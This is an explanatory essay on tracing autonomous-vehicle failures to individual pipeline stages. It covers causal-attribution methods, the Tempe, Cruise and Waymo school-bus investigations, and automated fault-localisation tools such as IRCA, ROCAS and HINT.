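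Wu and colleagues also found the effect in a real system that estimates distances from a pair of cameras and passes them to a car detector. A new distance model reduced the average error on its own test from 1.28 to 1.21, but the retrained car detector's average precision fell from 39.91 to 38.75. They think this happened because the new model was more accurate for nearby objects but less accurate for distant ones, and most of the cars were far away. Cancelling errors do not seem to be the reason here. One pedestrian detector's score fell further, from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test included only people within 20 metres. When the team also removed people beyond 20 metres from that detector's training data, the new distance model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

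### A gap between two specifications

Suppose perception's certificate covers pedestrians up to 30 metres away, and the planner's certificate guarantees a stop for anyone reported at least 40 metres ahead. The car is travelling at 70 kilometres per hour when perception reports a woman 30 metres ahead. The planner brakes immediately and as hard as it can, but the car needs 37 metres to stop.

Neither stage violated its check or made an error by the standard of its certificate. Replacing either output with one that meets the specification changes nothing, because both outputs already meet it. Neither stage passes the but-for test, no error was enough on its own to cause the failure, and both Shapley shares are zero. Premise 4, that every system failure includes a failure of some stage, is therefore false for this car.

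The investigator can get a different answer by holding the stages to a higher standard. If she gives the planner the true position of everyone on the road at any distance, the car stops in time and perception appears responsible. If she substitutes a planner that never drives too fast to stop within 30 metres, planning appears responsible. Either correction alone is now enough, so each stage has a share of one half. But these shares measure how far the stages fall short of an ideal that neither supplier promised to meet.

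An engineer could have found this gap before the accident by comparing the two contracts, since the planner assumes 40 metres and perception guarantees only 30. Whoever assembles the car is responsible for making that comparison. It is harder with learned components, which lack an explicit specification, as Wu and colleagues point out.

### Ideal substitution

Ideal substitution applies the definitions experimentally. The engineer first reruns the scene of a recorded failure several times unchanged to see how often the failure recurs. In the Apollo scene that Huai and colleagues described, the failure recurred in only 4 of 20 runs. She then replaces one stage's output with the correct one at every moment, lets the other stages run normally, and checks whether the run as a whole still fails. Replacing one stage at a time is the but-for test. Replacing every stage except one shows whether that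 stage's error was enough to cause the failure alone. Shapley shares require testing every combination of replaced stages, which means 16 versions of the run for four stages and 1,024 for ten.

Substituting the correct output for a stage's actual output requires knowing the correct output. A simulator can supply it for perception, but Wan and colleagues, whose tool automates the substitution, have no equivalent for planning. They know of no algorithm that reliably finds the best plan in the time available, and a developer who had one would not need to debug the planner. After a crash on a public road, the correct output may be unknown for perception too.

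Later stages may also react badly to a correct output. Suppose a detector often reports people who aren't there, so engineers have set the planner to ignore anyone who appears for less than half a second. In a rerun with perfect positions, the planner still waits half a second before responding to a woman who steps out from behind a van, and the car may still hit her. That result does not rule out perception as a cause, because the delay exists only to compensate for perception's false reports.

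Feedback can also make a harmless error look like a cause. Suppose perception misses a cyclist without consequence, then ten seconds later misses a woman on a crossing, and the car hits her. If the engineer corrects only the first output, the car slows for the cyclist and reaches the crossing two seconds later than it did, after the woman has gone. The missed cyclist therefore passes the but-for test, even though any other two-second delay would also have prevented the collision. The engineer can check for this by delaying the car without correcting either output.

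Halpern and Pearl mostly restrict their definition to models without feedback. They suggest handling loops by giving each event a time, so that perception's output at one second and its output at two seconds are separate variables. The engineer then has to identify the moment responsible as well as the stage. Researchers who study language-model agents do much the same when they look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In a car, though, the moments do not match between runs, so Wan and colleagues match messages by the car's position, speed and acceleration.

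They also assume that only one component is at fault, because two independent causes of the same violation would be extremely rare. That argument depends on premise 3 and would not hold if one hard scene caused errors in two stages.

### Repairing an image-captioning pipeline

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used people to supply the correct outputs. They studied a three-component system that captions photographs. A visual detector chooses words from a 1,000-word vocabulary to describe what is in the picture. A language model writes 500 likely captions from those words without access to the picture. A reranker then picks the caption that best matches the picture.

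The team hired online workers to repair each component's output for 1,000 images. Workers added or removed words in the detector's list, marked captions from the language model that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and chose the best caption from the reranker's top ten. The team then fed each repair back into the system, ran the remaining components, and asked workers to rate the final captions.

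| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help more than improving the reranker, but the experiment suggested the opposite. Learning this early can prevent months of work on the wrong component.

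But the gains depend on what the workers could do in each repair. When repairing the language model's output, they could remove bad captions but not write better ones, so 1.5 points probably understates what a better language model would achieve. When replacing the reranker, they could see the photograph and avoid captions that contained the detector's mistakes, so some of the 15.8 points may come from compensating for earlier components. Even so, they found no suitable caption among the ten for 19.2% of the images, and no reranker could have helped with those.

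Some repairs did not help. Correcting only the detector's activity words, such as "holding", left 57.1% of captions satisfactory, slightly fewer than with no repair. Correcting only the object words raised the figure to 69.1%, above the 68.0% from correcting both. The detector repairs also lowered the average ratings for language and common sense. When given the right verbs, the language model sometimes produced phrases such as "a woman holding an office".

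For one picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the language model gave a bear in glasses a low probability and produced a caption about a person instead.

Nushi and colleagues give three reasons why they could not always blame one component. Quality is a matter of degree, so every component may be partly right. The components are entangled, meaning that the quality of one depends on what it receives from another. Errors are also non-monotonic, meaning that improving one output can make the final result worse.

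Their example of entanglement is a caption that mentions a blender when the picture has none. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score. The language model built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. Each component contributed, and the team saw no way to separate their effects.

The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from repairing everything. The components could still interact substantially, because an average can hide the fact that a repair improved some images and made others worse. Shapley shares would partly account for interactions, but they require results for all eight combinations of repairs. Nushi and colleagues report five, leaving out the three in which two components are repaired.

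### Repair, accountability and the next test

A developer deciding what to repair needs the but-for test, which checks whether correcting a stage's error would have prevented the failure. If no single correction would have, the test should be extended to groups of stages. When deciding what to test next, the developer should look for errors that were sufficient on their own to cause the failure, since these will reproduce it even when everything else is correct.

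*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for obstacles on a simulated track. In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to reproduce the collision with all the others removed. Removing obstacle 3 from the full scene did not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 were also enough. Removing 1 and 3 together did prevent it, but those two alone could not reproduce it, so knowing which obstacles can reproduce a crash does not establish which removals would prevent it, or vice versa.

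Accountability depends on what each party promised and what it could have known. The first failed check is a natural starting point because it compares a supplier's output with an agreed standard. Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that what someone should have known may matter more in law than what they did know.

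If the car would have avoided the woman only with both perception and planning corrected, the developer has to repair both stages. A tester can give the planner her true position, without running perception, and expect the car to hit her again. A court might still hold only the planner's supplier liable, if any competent review would have caught the planner measuring from the wrong axle but could have missed the perception error.

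## Tracing robotaxi failures to a stage: Tempe, San Francisco and the school-bus recall

Premise 4 is that every failure of the whole system includes a failure of some stage. This is harder to test on a real crash than on an invented crossing, because investigators have to reconstruct each stage's output from the car's records and often have no specification to compare it with. Three American cases have enough public documents to try the test: Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023, and Waymo robotaxis that have driven past stopped school buses since 2025.

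### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 63 kilometres per hour, and she died at the scene. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the software's records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

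| Seconds before impact | The software classified her as | It predicted that she would |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | (no prediction) |
| 5.2 | Other | Stay where she was |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stay where she was |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travel along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Travel along the left lane or stay put, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stay where she was |
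| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travel along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stay put, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Be fully in the SUV's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave objects classified as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time her classification changed, it treated her as a new object with no past movement.

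At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Because the software often raised false alarms, Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for the first second of an emergency while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

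According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system did not report any sensor or system failure during the trip.

### What would have changed the outcome

Nobody has published a rerun of the Tempe crash with only the classification corrected. The software did not assign a goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from their measured speed as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It might therefore have predicted this pedestrian's crossing if it had classified her correctly and steadily from 5.6 seconds before impact. A correct classification that first appeared at 2.6 seconds would have started with no tracking history, as each of the software's other new classifications did.

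The case in which the software keeps the history but still misclassifies her is also untested. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds the software had a little history and still predicted that she would travel along the lane. A full history would have included several seconds of sideways movement, but nobody knows whether that would have outweighed the goal the software assumed for a vehicle or bicycle.

Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk and no longer held back braking. Uber reported that the software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres, began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided her. The software also contained other changes, so the simulation does not show which ones prevented the crash. It does suggest that the one-second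 delay would not have mattered if the earlier stages had worked, because the simulated car started braking long before there was an emergency.

Braking immediately at 1.2 seconds would have helped, but how much depends on Uber's other limits. The SUV was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 21 metres from the point of impact. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops in

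$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 27 \text{ m}, \qquad \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 9} \approx 21 \text{ m}$$

Braking at Uber's limit of 7 m/s², the SUV would still have hit her, but at about 32 kilometres per hour instead of 63. At 9 m/s², roughly what the police found the SUV could manage on that road, it would have needed almost exactly the distance it had to stop. Both figures assume full braking from the start. Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase to 5 m/s³, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. Removing only the one-second delay would probably have reduced the impact speed to about 55 kilometres per hour. These are rough estimates. The NTSB concluded more generally that it was riskier to test a car that would not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.

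The SUV had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to get past. In the other three it hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour. Volvo has an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research in the UK recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and a standard car of the same model avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

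The evidence is strongest for the operator's role. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have been able to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It calculated that she would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. Full braking would then have stopped the SUV in 2.1 seconds. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the SUV along the same road at night could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 194 metres. The actual operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

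### The NTSB's causes and the stages

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures at Uber, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against operators becoming complacent. It also listed two other contributing factors, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

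None of these causes is a software stage. The NTSB examined the software's limitations as risks that Uber should have anticipated and managed. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks.

Whether any stage failed depends on what the stage check compares. If it compares the classification with what was on the road, perception failed throughout. If it compares only the object's position, perception may well have passed, because it tracked the pedestrian until the impact. Prediction discarded her history and planning withheld braking, both by design, and the NTSB cites no requirement that either stage violated. Premise 4 therefore still holds at Tempe if engineers compare outputs with reality, but it is much harder to defend if they compare each stage with its own design.

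The time window also matters, because the rule that Wang and colleagues used for MoDitector considers only errors in the last half second before a collision. By then the software had correctly placed the woman in the SUV's path but planned a slowdown far too gentle to avoid her, so planning would fail its check. The rule would ignore the five classification changes listed individually in the table, and those between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before the collision, because they happened too early.

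The operator was in effect the software's backup, so a fault tree would put her failure and the software's under an AND gate. Multiplying their failure rates would be wrong, because the two were not independent. The NTSB cites research finding that people supervise an automated system less well as its failures become rarer, and this operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car about five months before the crash.

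### A woman under a robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise commissioned an outside investigation, in which a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the investigation's scattered timings into one sequence.

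The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. About a second later the robotaxi's software lost track of her, and it then recognised her only intermittently. She entered its lane 6.6 metres ahead, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided the collision. The software sent the braking command half a second later, in response to an unidentified obstacle rather than a pedestrian it was tracking. The car hit her at 30 kilometres per hour, and its left front wheel ran over her.

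The software then classified this frontal impact as a side collision. Cruise's cars were supposed to pull out of traffic after many types of collision, and this car began to do so. An error in its map data also contributed to the decision to move. The car set off 0.05 seconds after stopping and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 kilometres per hour. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. The car stopped because the software detected a slipping wheel, which the woman's trapped body had caused. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

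Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) locates the defect in the collision detection subsystem, the part of the software that detects a collision and chooses what to do next. The recall covered 950 systems, and the remedy was an update to that subsystem. Cruise stated that with the update the car would have remained stationary after the first stop. If that is right, the defect was a but-for cause of the dragging. But the update would not have prevented the car from hitting and running over the woman in the first place. An investigator who starts from the dragging will therefore look for a different stage than one who starts from the first impact.

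Koopman starts earlier, when the robotaxi sped up from 9 to 22 kilometres per hour while the woman was walking across its lane. Its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She was, but the higher speed left the car less time to react when she came back. At 4.8 seconds before impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not consider that possibility. Koopman also criticises several decisions that made the dragging possible, including that the software stopped tracking a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit nearby, and that Cruise let the car move after a collision without approval from a remote assistant. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify them.

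Several of these corrections would probably have prevented the dragging on their own. For example, a rule to wait for a remote assistant would have kept the car still even if the software had misclassified the collision. The but-for test therefore cannot justify singling out collision detection. Cruise's diagnosis has the advantage of being specific enough to test in a simulator, while Koopman provides no rerun for most of his suggestions. But fixing only collision detection leaves the other weaknesses in place, including the software's tendency to lose track of a person another vehicle has just hit.

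The two accounts also differ about the woman's position. Cruise says the Nissan threw her onto the ground in front of the robotaxi, and it defines the problem as one that can follow a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground. Koopman concludes that she was at least partly on the robotaxi's hood before it ran over her. If so, Cruise may have described the triggering condition too narrowly, and similar collisions may recur more often than its estimate of once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

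A stage can fail its check even though Exponent found no failure. The collision detector reported a side impact when the impact was frontal, so it was wrong even though it may have worked exactly as built. This is a functional insufficiency, and premise 4 covers it as long as the stage check compares the output with what happened. The first impact is less clear because nobody seems to have required the prediction stage to anticipate a collision between two other road users. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard, sometimes judging the car as a machine with better reactions than a person and sometimes excusing it because a person could not have reacted in time. The prediction stage could fail by the first standard even if it passed by the second.

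### A change to prediction and a rule about buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it near students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation the following month (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

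Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed on 10 December 2025, covers 3,067 vehicles and attributes the behaviour to an interaction between long-standing features and a new software release. The features were meant to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and had not caused this problem before. The release, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, the software in a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

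An engineer who asked what had changed would suspect prediction, but Waymo changed the priorities, so that staying still for a school bus with its signals on now outranks getting out of another vehicle's way. Reversing the prediction change would probably have stopped this behaviour too, but Waymo's fix is more durable because a later change to prediction should not bring the problem back. The company does not say whether the new predictions were more accurate than the old ones. If they were, this would resemble the self-defeating improvements that Wu and colleagues describe, and certifying the prediction stage alone might have counted the change as an improvement.

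Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones, does not separate the stages this clearly. It attributes the problem to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone, which leaves open whether the fault lay in planning, perception or both.

Waymo installed the school-bus update on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It linked the behaviour to 12 citations and no collisions. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district in Texas had documented. In a letter reported by GovTech, the district said the updates were "clearly not working as intended". In December, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said it believed the fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service in school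 districts.

### The remote assistant's answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the update was complete, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

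The wrong answer came just before the car moved, but the NTSB has not named it as the cause. The agency was still determining the probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March 2026. The account does not say what the assistant could see or whether the car would have stayed put after a "Yes", and both matter for a stage check. If the video clearly showed the lights and stop arms, the assistant's answer was unacceptable given the input. If it did not, the problem may lie in the camera, the video link or the way the software framed the question. A stage check should also examine why the car needed to ask.

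NHTSA's published documents do not attribute any incident to a remote worker either. In a December letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked about the role of remote assistance and requested video of any assistant's involvement. Waymo's recall report does not mention remote assistance.

### Incidents after the repair

On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified came after Waymo said it had completed the repair. The regulator will assess the remedy and try to determine what caused the later incidents, but opening the query is not a finding that the remedy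 failed.

The later incidents do establish that the update did not eliminate the behaviour. They do not establish that Waymo was wrong about the original cause, because the same outcome can have several explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Waymo misdiagnosed the original incidents | The cars still pass the bus when engineers rerun the 2025 scenes with only the priorities corrected |
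| The diagnosis was right but the repair was incomplete | In later incidents, cars still drove on because the software determined that they were blocking a priority vehicle |
| Another cause leads to the same behaviour | In later incidents, cars drove on for a different reason, such as a remote assistant's answer |
| The repair or a later update introduced a new fault | The behaviour returns with one software version and is absent from reruns with the version before it |

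The published sequence of the January incident best fits another cause, since the car moved after the assistant answered. But this is only one incident, and the NTSB's account does not rule out the old problem. The incidents could also have different causes.

Even if most incidents came after the repair, they may not have become more frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, while almost a year passed between the repair and the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 36 weeks of school. Most would have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.8. The fleet's mileage could also have changed, and publicity could have led schools to report more incidents. A fair comparison would use incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus. In its December letter, NHTSA asked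 Waymo for the number of encounters.

In its main reply to the query, Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This reply has a similar weakness, because citations undercount the behaviour. The earliest event in Waymo's recall report, on 22 September 2025, came from the company's monitoring and led to no citation.

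Investigators need the car's records to find the cause of each later incident. In its letter, NHTSA asks for video synchronised with the car's planned path, the predicted paths of other road users and, where those do not explain the car's behaviour, further data from perception and planning. With these records, investigators could check whether a car that passed a bus after 17 November 2025 had again determined that it was in the way.

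## Automatic fault localisation in driving and inspection software

A developer whose car crashes in a simulator is better placed to find the fault than the investigators in Tempe or Austin, because the simulator records the true position of every object and the developer can rerun the scene. But a single run produces thousands of messages, and according to Wan and colleagues, a researcher who knows the software commonly needs half a day or more to understand one failed drive. Several groups have therefore automated the search. Some rerun the scene with ideal stages, some use a language model to analyse one recording, and others distort the input many times and count how often each stage goes wrong.

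### Rerunning a scene with ideal stages

Wan and colleagues published an early method of this kind in January 2024. It applies ideal substitution to Apollo in a fixed order:

1. The program gives the planner correct inputs, makes the car follow the planned path exactly, and reruns the scene. If the car still breaks the rule, the program attributes the failure to planning.
2. If the car now drives properly, the program rules out planning. It then corrects perception, prediction, control and localisation one at a time, and reports the first one whose correction prevents the failure.
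3. Within that component, it looks for the last moment at which switching to correct outputs would still have prevented the failure, halving the search range with each rerun. For planning, it reports the first planned path that itself breaks a rule.

Planning comes first because there is no ideal planner to substitute, so the program can identify it only by elimination.

The program identified the right component for all eight real bugs in the test, taking at most 17 minutes for each. The team had searched 9,711 accepted changes to Apollo's code but could reconstruct only six bugs that made the car drive wrongly, and took the other two from an earlier study. Seven of the eight bugs were in planning, so a program that always chose planning would have been right seven times. The roughly 40 faults that the team injected are better evidence because they covered all five components. The program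 identified the right component for every injected fault and the exact message for all but one.

A developer who knows which message is faulty can also use it to find the faulty code. In one case, Apollo stopped for two obstacles that were completely outside its lane. Wan and colleagues compared the lines of code that ran during the bad planning decision with those that ran during a good one. This narrowed the search from 400,000 lines to 53, which included the check for whether the car had enough room to pass.

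The procedure always reports a single component, even if two are wrong. Suppose the car's planner measures from the rear axle and its perception places the woman 3 metres too far away. The car would still hit her with perfect perception, so the program attributes the collision to planning. If a developer then repairs only the planner, the car still hits her. If perception's error is small enough that correcting either component would have saved her, the program reports perception and rules out planning, although the planner was wrong too.

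It would also report perception as the faulty stage in the car whose planner needs 40 metres' warning but whose perception guarantees only 30, even though the perception supplier had met that guarantee.

Wan and colleagues assume that only one component is faulty, based on a calculation that treats faults as independent. They cite up to 18,000 miles between the times a Waymo car stopped driving itself, infer that a particular bug appears in less than one mile in 18,000, and square that figure to get a chance of one in 324 million that two bugs appear in the same mile. But if 5% of the failures of each of two equally reliable components had a shared cause, about one failed run in 40 would involve both.

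### Two faults in one perception system

In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (2025), Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested Wan and colleagues' method on the perception modules of Autoware, another open-source driving system. When they injected one fault, the method found the faulty module 91% of the time on average. When they injected two, it found only 43% of the faulty modules, because it stops searching after finding one.

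Their own method, IRCA, keeps searching. Where two branches of the perception system merge, it corrects one branch and checks whether the merged result becomes right, to determine which branch to examine further. It then corrects the first half of that branch's modules. If the failure persists, the second half must contain a fault. IRCA also tests the first half separately, so that a later fault cannot hide an earlier one. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed faults and false alarms, averaged 97% with one injected fault and 89% with two.

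IRCA covers only faults that could each cause the failure alone. It could therefore handle the car that needs both corrections, but not the car that either correction alone would save. IRCA's developers found no failures of the second type among the bugs reported for Autoware, but such failures do occur in other pipelines, such as the captioning system that mentioned a non-existent blender.

Ruling out a stage can be useful too. In one Autoware bug, the car stopped at the foot of an uphill ramp as if the ramp were an obstacle. IRCA ruled out object recognition, and further analysis showed that the planner was receiving unfiltered laser points as well as the list of objects from perception. The list was correct, but the raw points included the surface of the ramp. A certificate for object recognition would not have covered the connection that sent raw points to the planner.

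The team also tried IRCA on a real car that had missed a pedestrian and a traffic cone. People at the scene knew what was there, so the team did not need a simulator to provide the ground truth. This is practical for a stationary cone in a planned test, but much less so for an unexpected crash.

### Changing the scene and the settings

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) locates faults without needing a correct output from every stage. The program recreates an accident in a simulator and changes the surroundings until the accident no longer happens. It then compares the messages from the two runs to find the first module that behaved differently, and varies that module's settings in the original scene.

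In one example, a car stopped suddenly in a roundabout. Removing a red truck from the scene prevented the stop. The truck looked enough like a red light that a neural network gave a probability of about 0.2 that the car should brake. The software braked whenever this probability was above 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.5 let the car continue.

Comparing messages matters because Apollo has more than 1,100 settings, too many to try. Feng and colleagues tested the method on 144 accidents of 12 types. But even if changing a setting prevents one accident, that setting is not necessarily the fault. With a threshold of 0.5, the car might drive through a real red light that the network rated at 0.3. Retraining the network to distinguish trucks from traffic lights could be safer.

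### Reasoning about one recording

*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HINT, a program that uses language models to diagnose a failure without rerunning it. HINT first finds the period in which the car broke a rule, draws the traffic on a map and has a model describe the scene. A language-model agent then proposes faults and tests them one at a time against the recording.

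Each test checks whether a module's output makes sense given its inputs, how later modules used it, and the traffic around the car. The agent then judges whether an abnormal output was the original fault, an effect of an earlier fault, a reaction that compensated for an earlier fault, or an unrelated oddity. It discards or refines the hypothesis and continues testing until it has a specific answer.

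An Apollo car failed to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle although there was room. The planner kept the car behind it because the prediction module had wrongly forecast that the vehicle would get in the way. Waiting was a reasonable response to that forecast, so the original fault was in the prediction module, which has more than 29,000 lines of code. A filter was supposed to discard only predicted lane changes by vehicles close to the car, but it also discarded their other predicted paths.

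To find such code, HINT lists the tasks that the module performed during the failure. One agent works out from the documentation what each task should do, without seeing the code. Another works out from the code what it actually does, without seeing the documentation. HINT compares the two descriptions and gives each task a suspicion score:

$$S = \frac{1}{N} + \left(V - \frac{1}{N}\right) R_g R_c$$

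*N* is the number of candidate tasks and *V* is the size of the mismatch. *R_g* measures how well the documentation supports the intended behaviour, and *R_c* measures how much of the relevant code the agent analysed. With ten tasks, a mismatch of 0.8, *R_g* at 0.5 and *R_c* at 0.9, the score is 0.42. If poor documentation lowers *R_g* to 0.2, the score falls to 0.23. HINT discards tasks that score below 0.3, so it could miss a serious bug in a badly documented task.

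Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 72 Apollo cases, 63 with injected faults and nine with real bugs. HINT identified the correct module for eight of the nine real bugs. Without the scene description, it identified three, and half of its attempts timed out. The table compares the complete search with Claude Code, a general coding agent that received the failure record, the documentation and the code. A class is a unit of code that groups related functions.

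| Correct location found | HINT, real bugs | Claude Code, real bugs | HINT, injected faults | Claude Code, injected faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class, first guess | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 27 of 63 | 16 of 63 |
| Class, within five guesses | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 42 of 63 | 18 of 63 |
| Function, within ten guesses | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 51 of 63 | 16 of 63 |

HINT found the faulty class within five guesses for 77.8% of the real bugs, only two more bugs than Claude Code. Its advantage was clearer on the injected faults. HINT found the faulty module in eight of nine cases, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 52% to over 99%. The real bugs also come from public code changes, so their fixes may have been in the language models' training data.

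### Tests with one known fault

Zheng and colleagues built each test case from a version of Apollo that completed a scene correctly. They restored an old version of one function or introduced a fault, and kept the case only if the car then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but a single change is always enough to explain it. HINT likewise assumes one dominant faulty module.

Each of Wan and colleagues' test cases also contains one known fault. IRCA's developers used cases with several faults, but left out faults that cause a failure only in combination. Ordinary failures may be harder to attribute to one stage, as in the MoDitector study, where the checks often could not single one out. A method could score perfectly on single-fault cases and still be little help with other failures. A better benchmark would include pairs of faults that each cause a failure separately,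 pairs that cause one only together, and failures in which every stage passes its check. For some of these cases, the correct answer would be "both" or "no single stage".

HINT's test cases also exclude failures that appear more than five seconds after the fault takes effect. In Tempe, the software first misclassified the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and a car that takes a wrong turn may not get stuck until a minute later. None of the cases contains a perception fault, because to include one, Zheng and colleagues would need reproducible failures with reliable labels. HINT does not rerun the scene, but it reconstructs the traffic partly from the simulator's own data. On a public road, it would have to rely more on what the car had perceived.

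### Counting failures over many distorted images

Chowdhury and D'Souza look for weak stages across many runs instead of explaining one failure. Their program, SETA, tests a vision system for a railway maintenance vehicle. In this system, a detector finds objects such as signals and speed signs, and five classifiers interpret particular types of object, such as one that reads the limit on speed signs.

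SETA runs the system on an image and again on a copy with added fog, snow, blur or other distortion, then checks whether each stage's output stayed consistent. A classifier must give the same answer both times. The detector must not report new objects or change the type of an object it still reports, and its boxes must closely overlap the original ones. These checks need no human labels, but a stage that is wrong in the same way both times will pass.

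SETA's failure-contribution score for a stage is the proportion of failed runs in which that stage failed its check. If *Z_i(r)* is 1 when stage *i* fails in run *r*, and *F(r)* is 1 when any stage does, then

$$FC_i = \frac{\sum_r Z_i(r)F(r)}{\sum_r F(r)}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{FC_i}{\sum_j FC_j}$$

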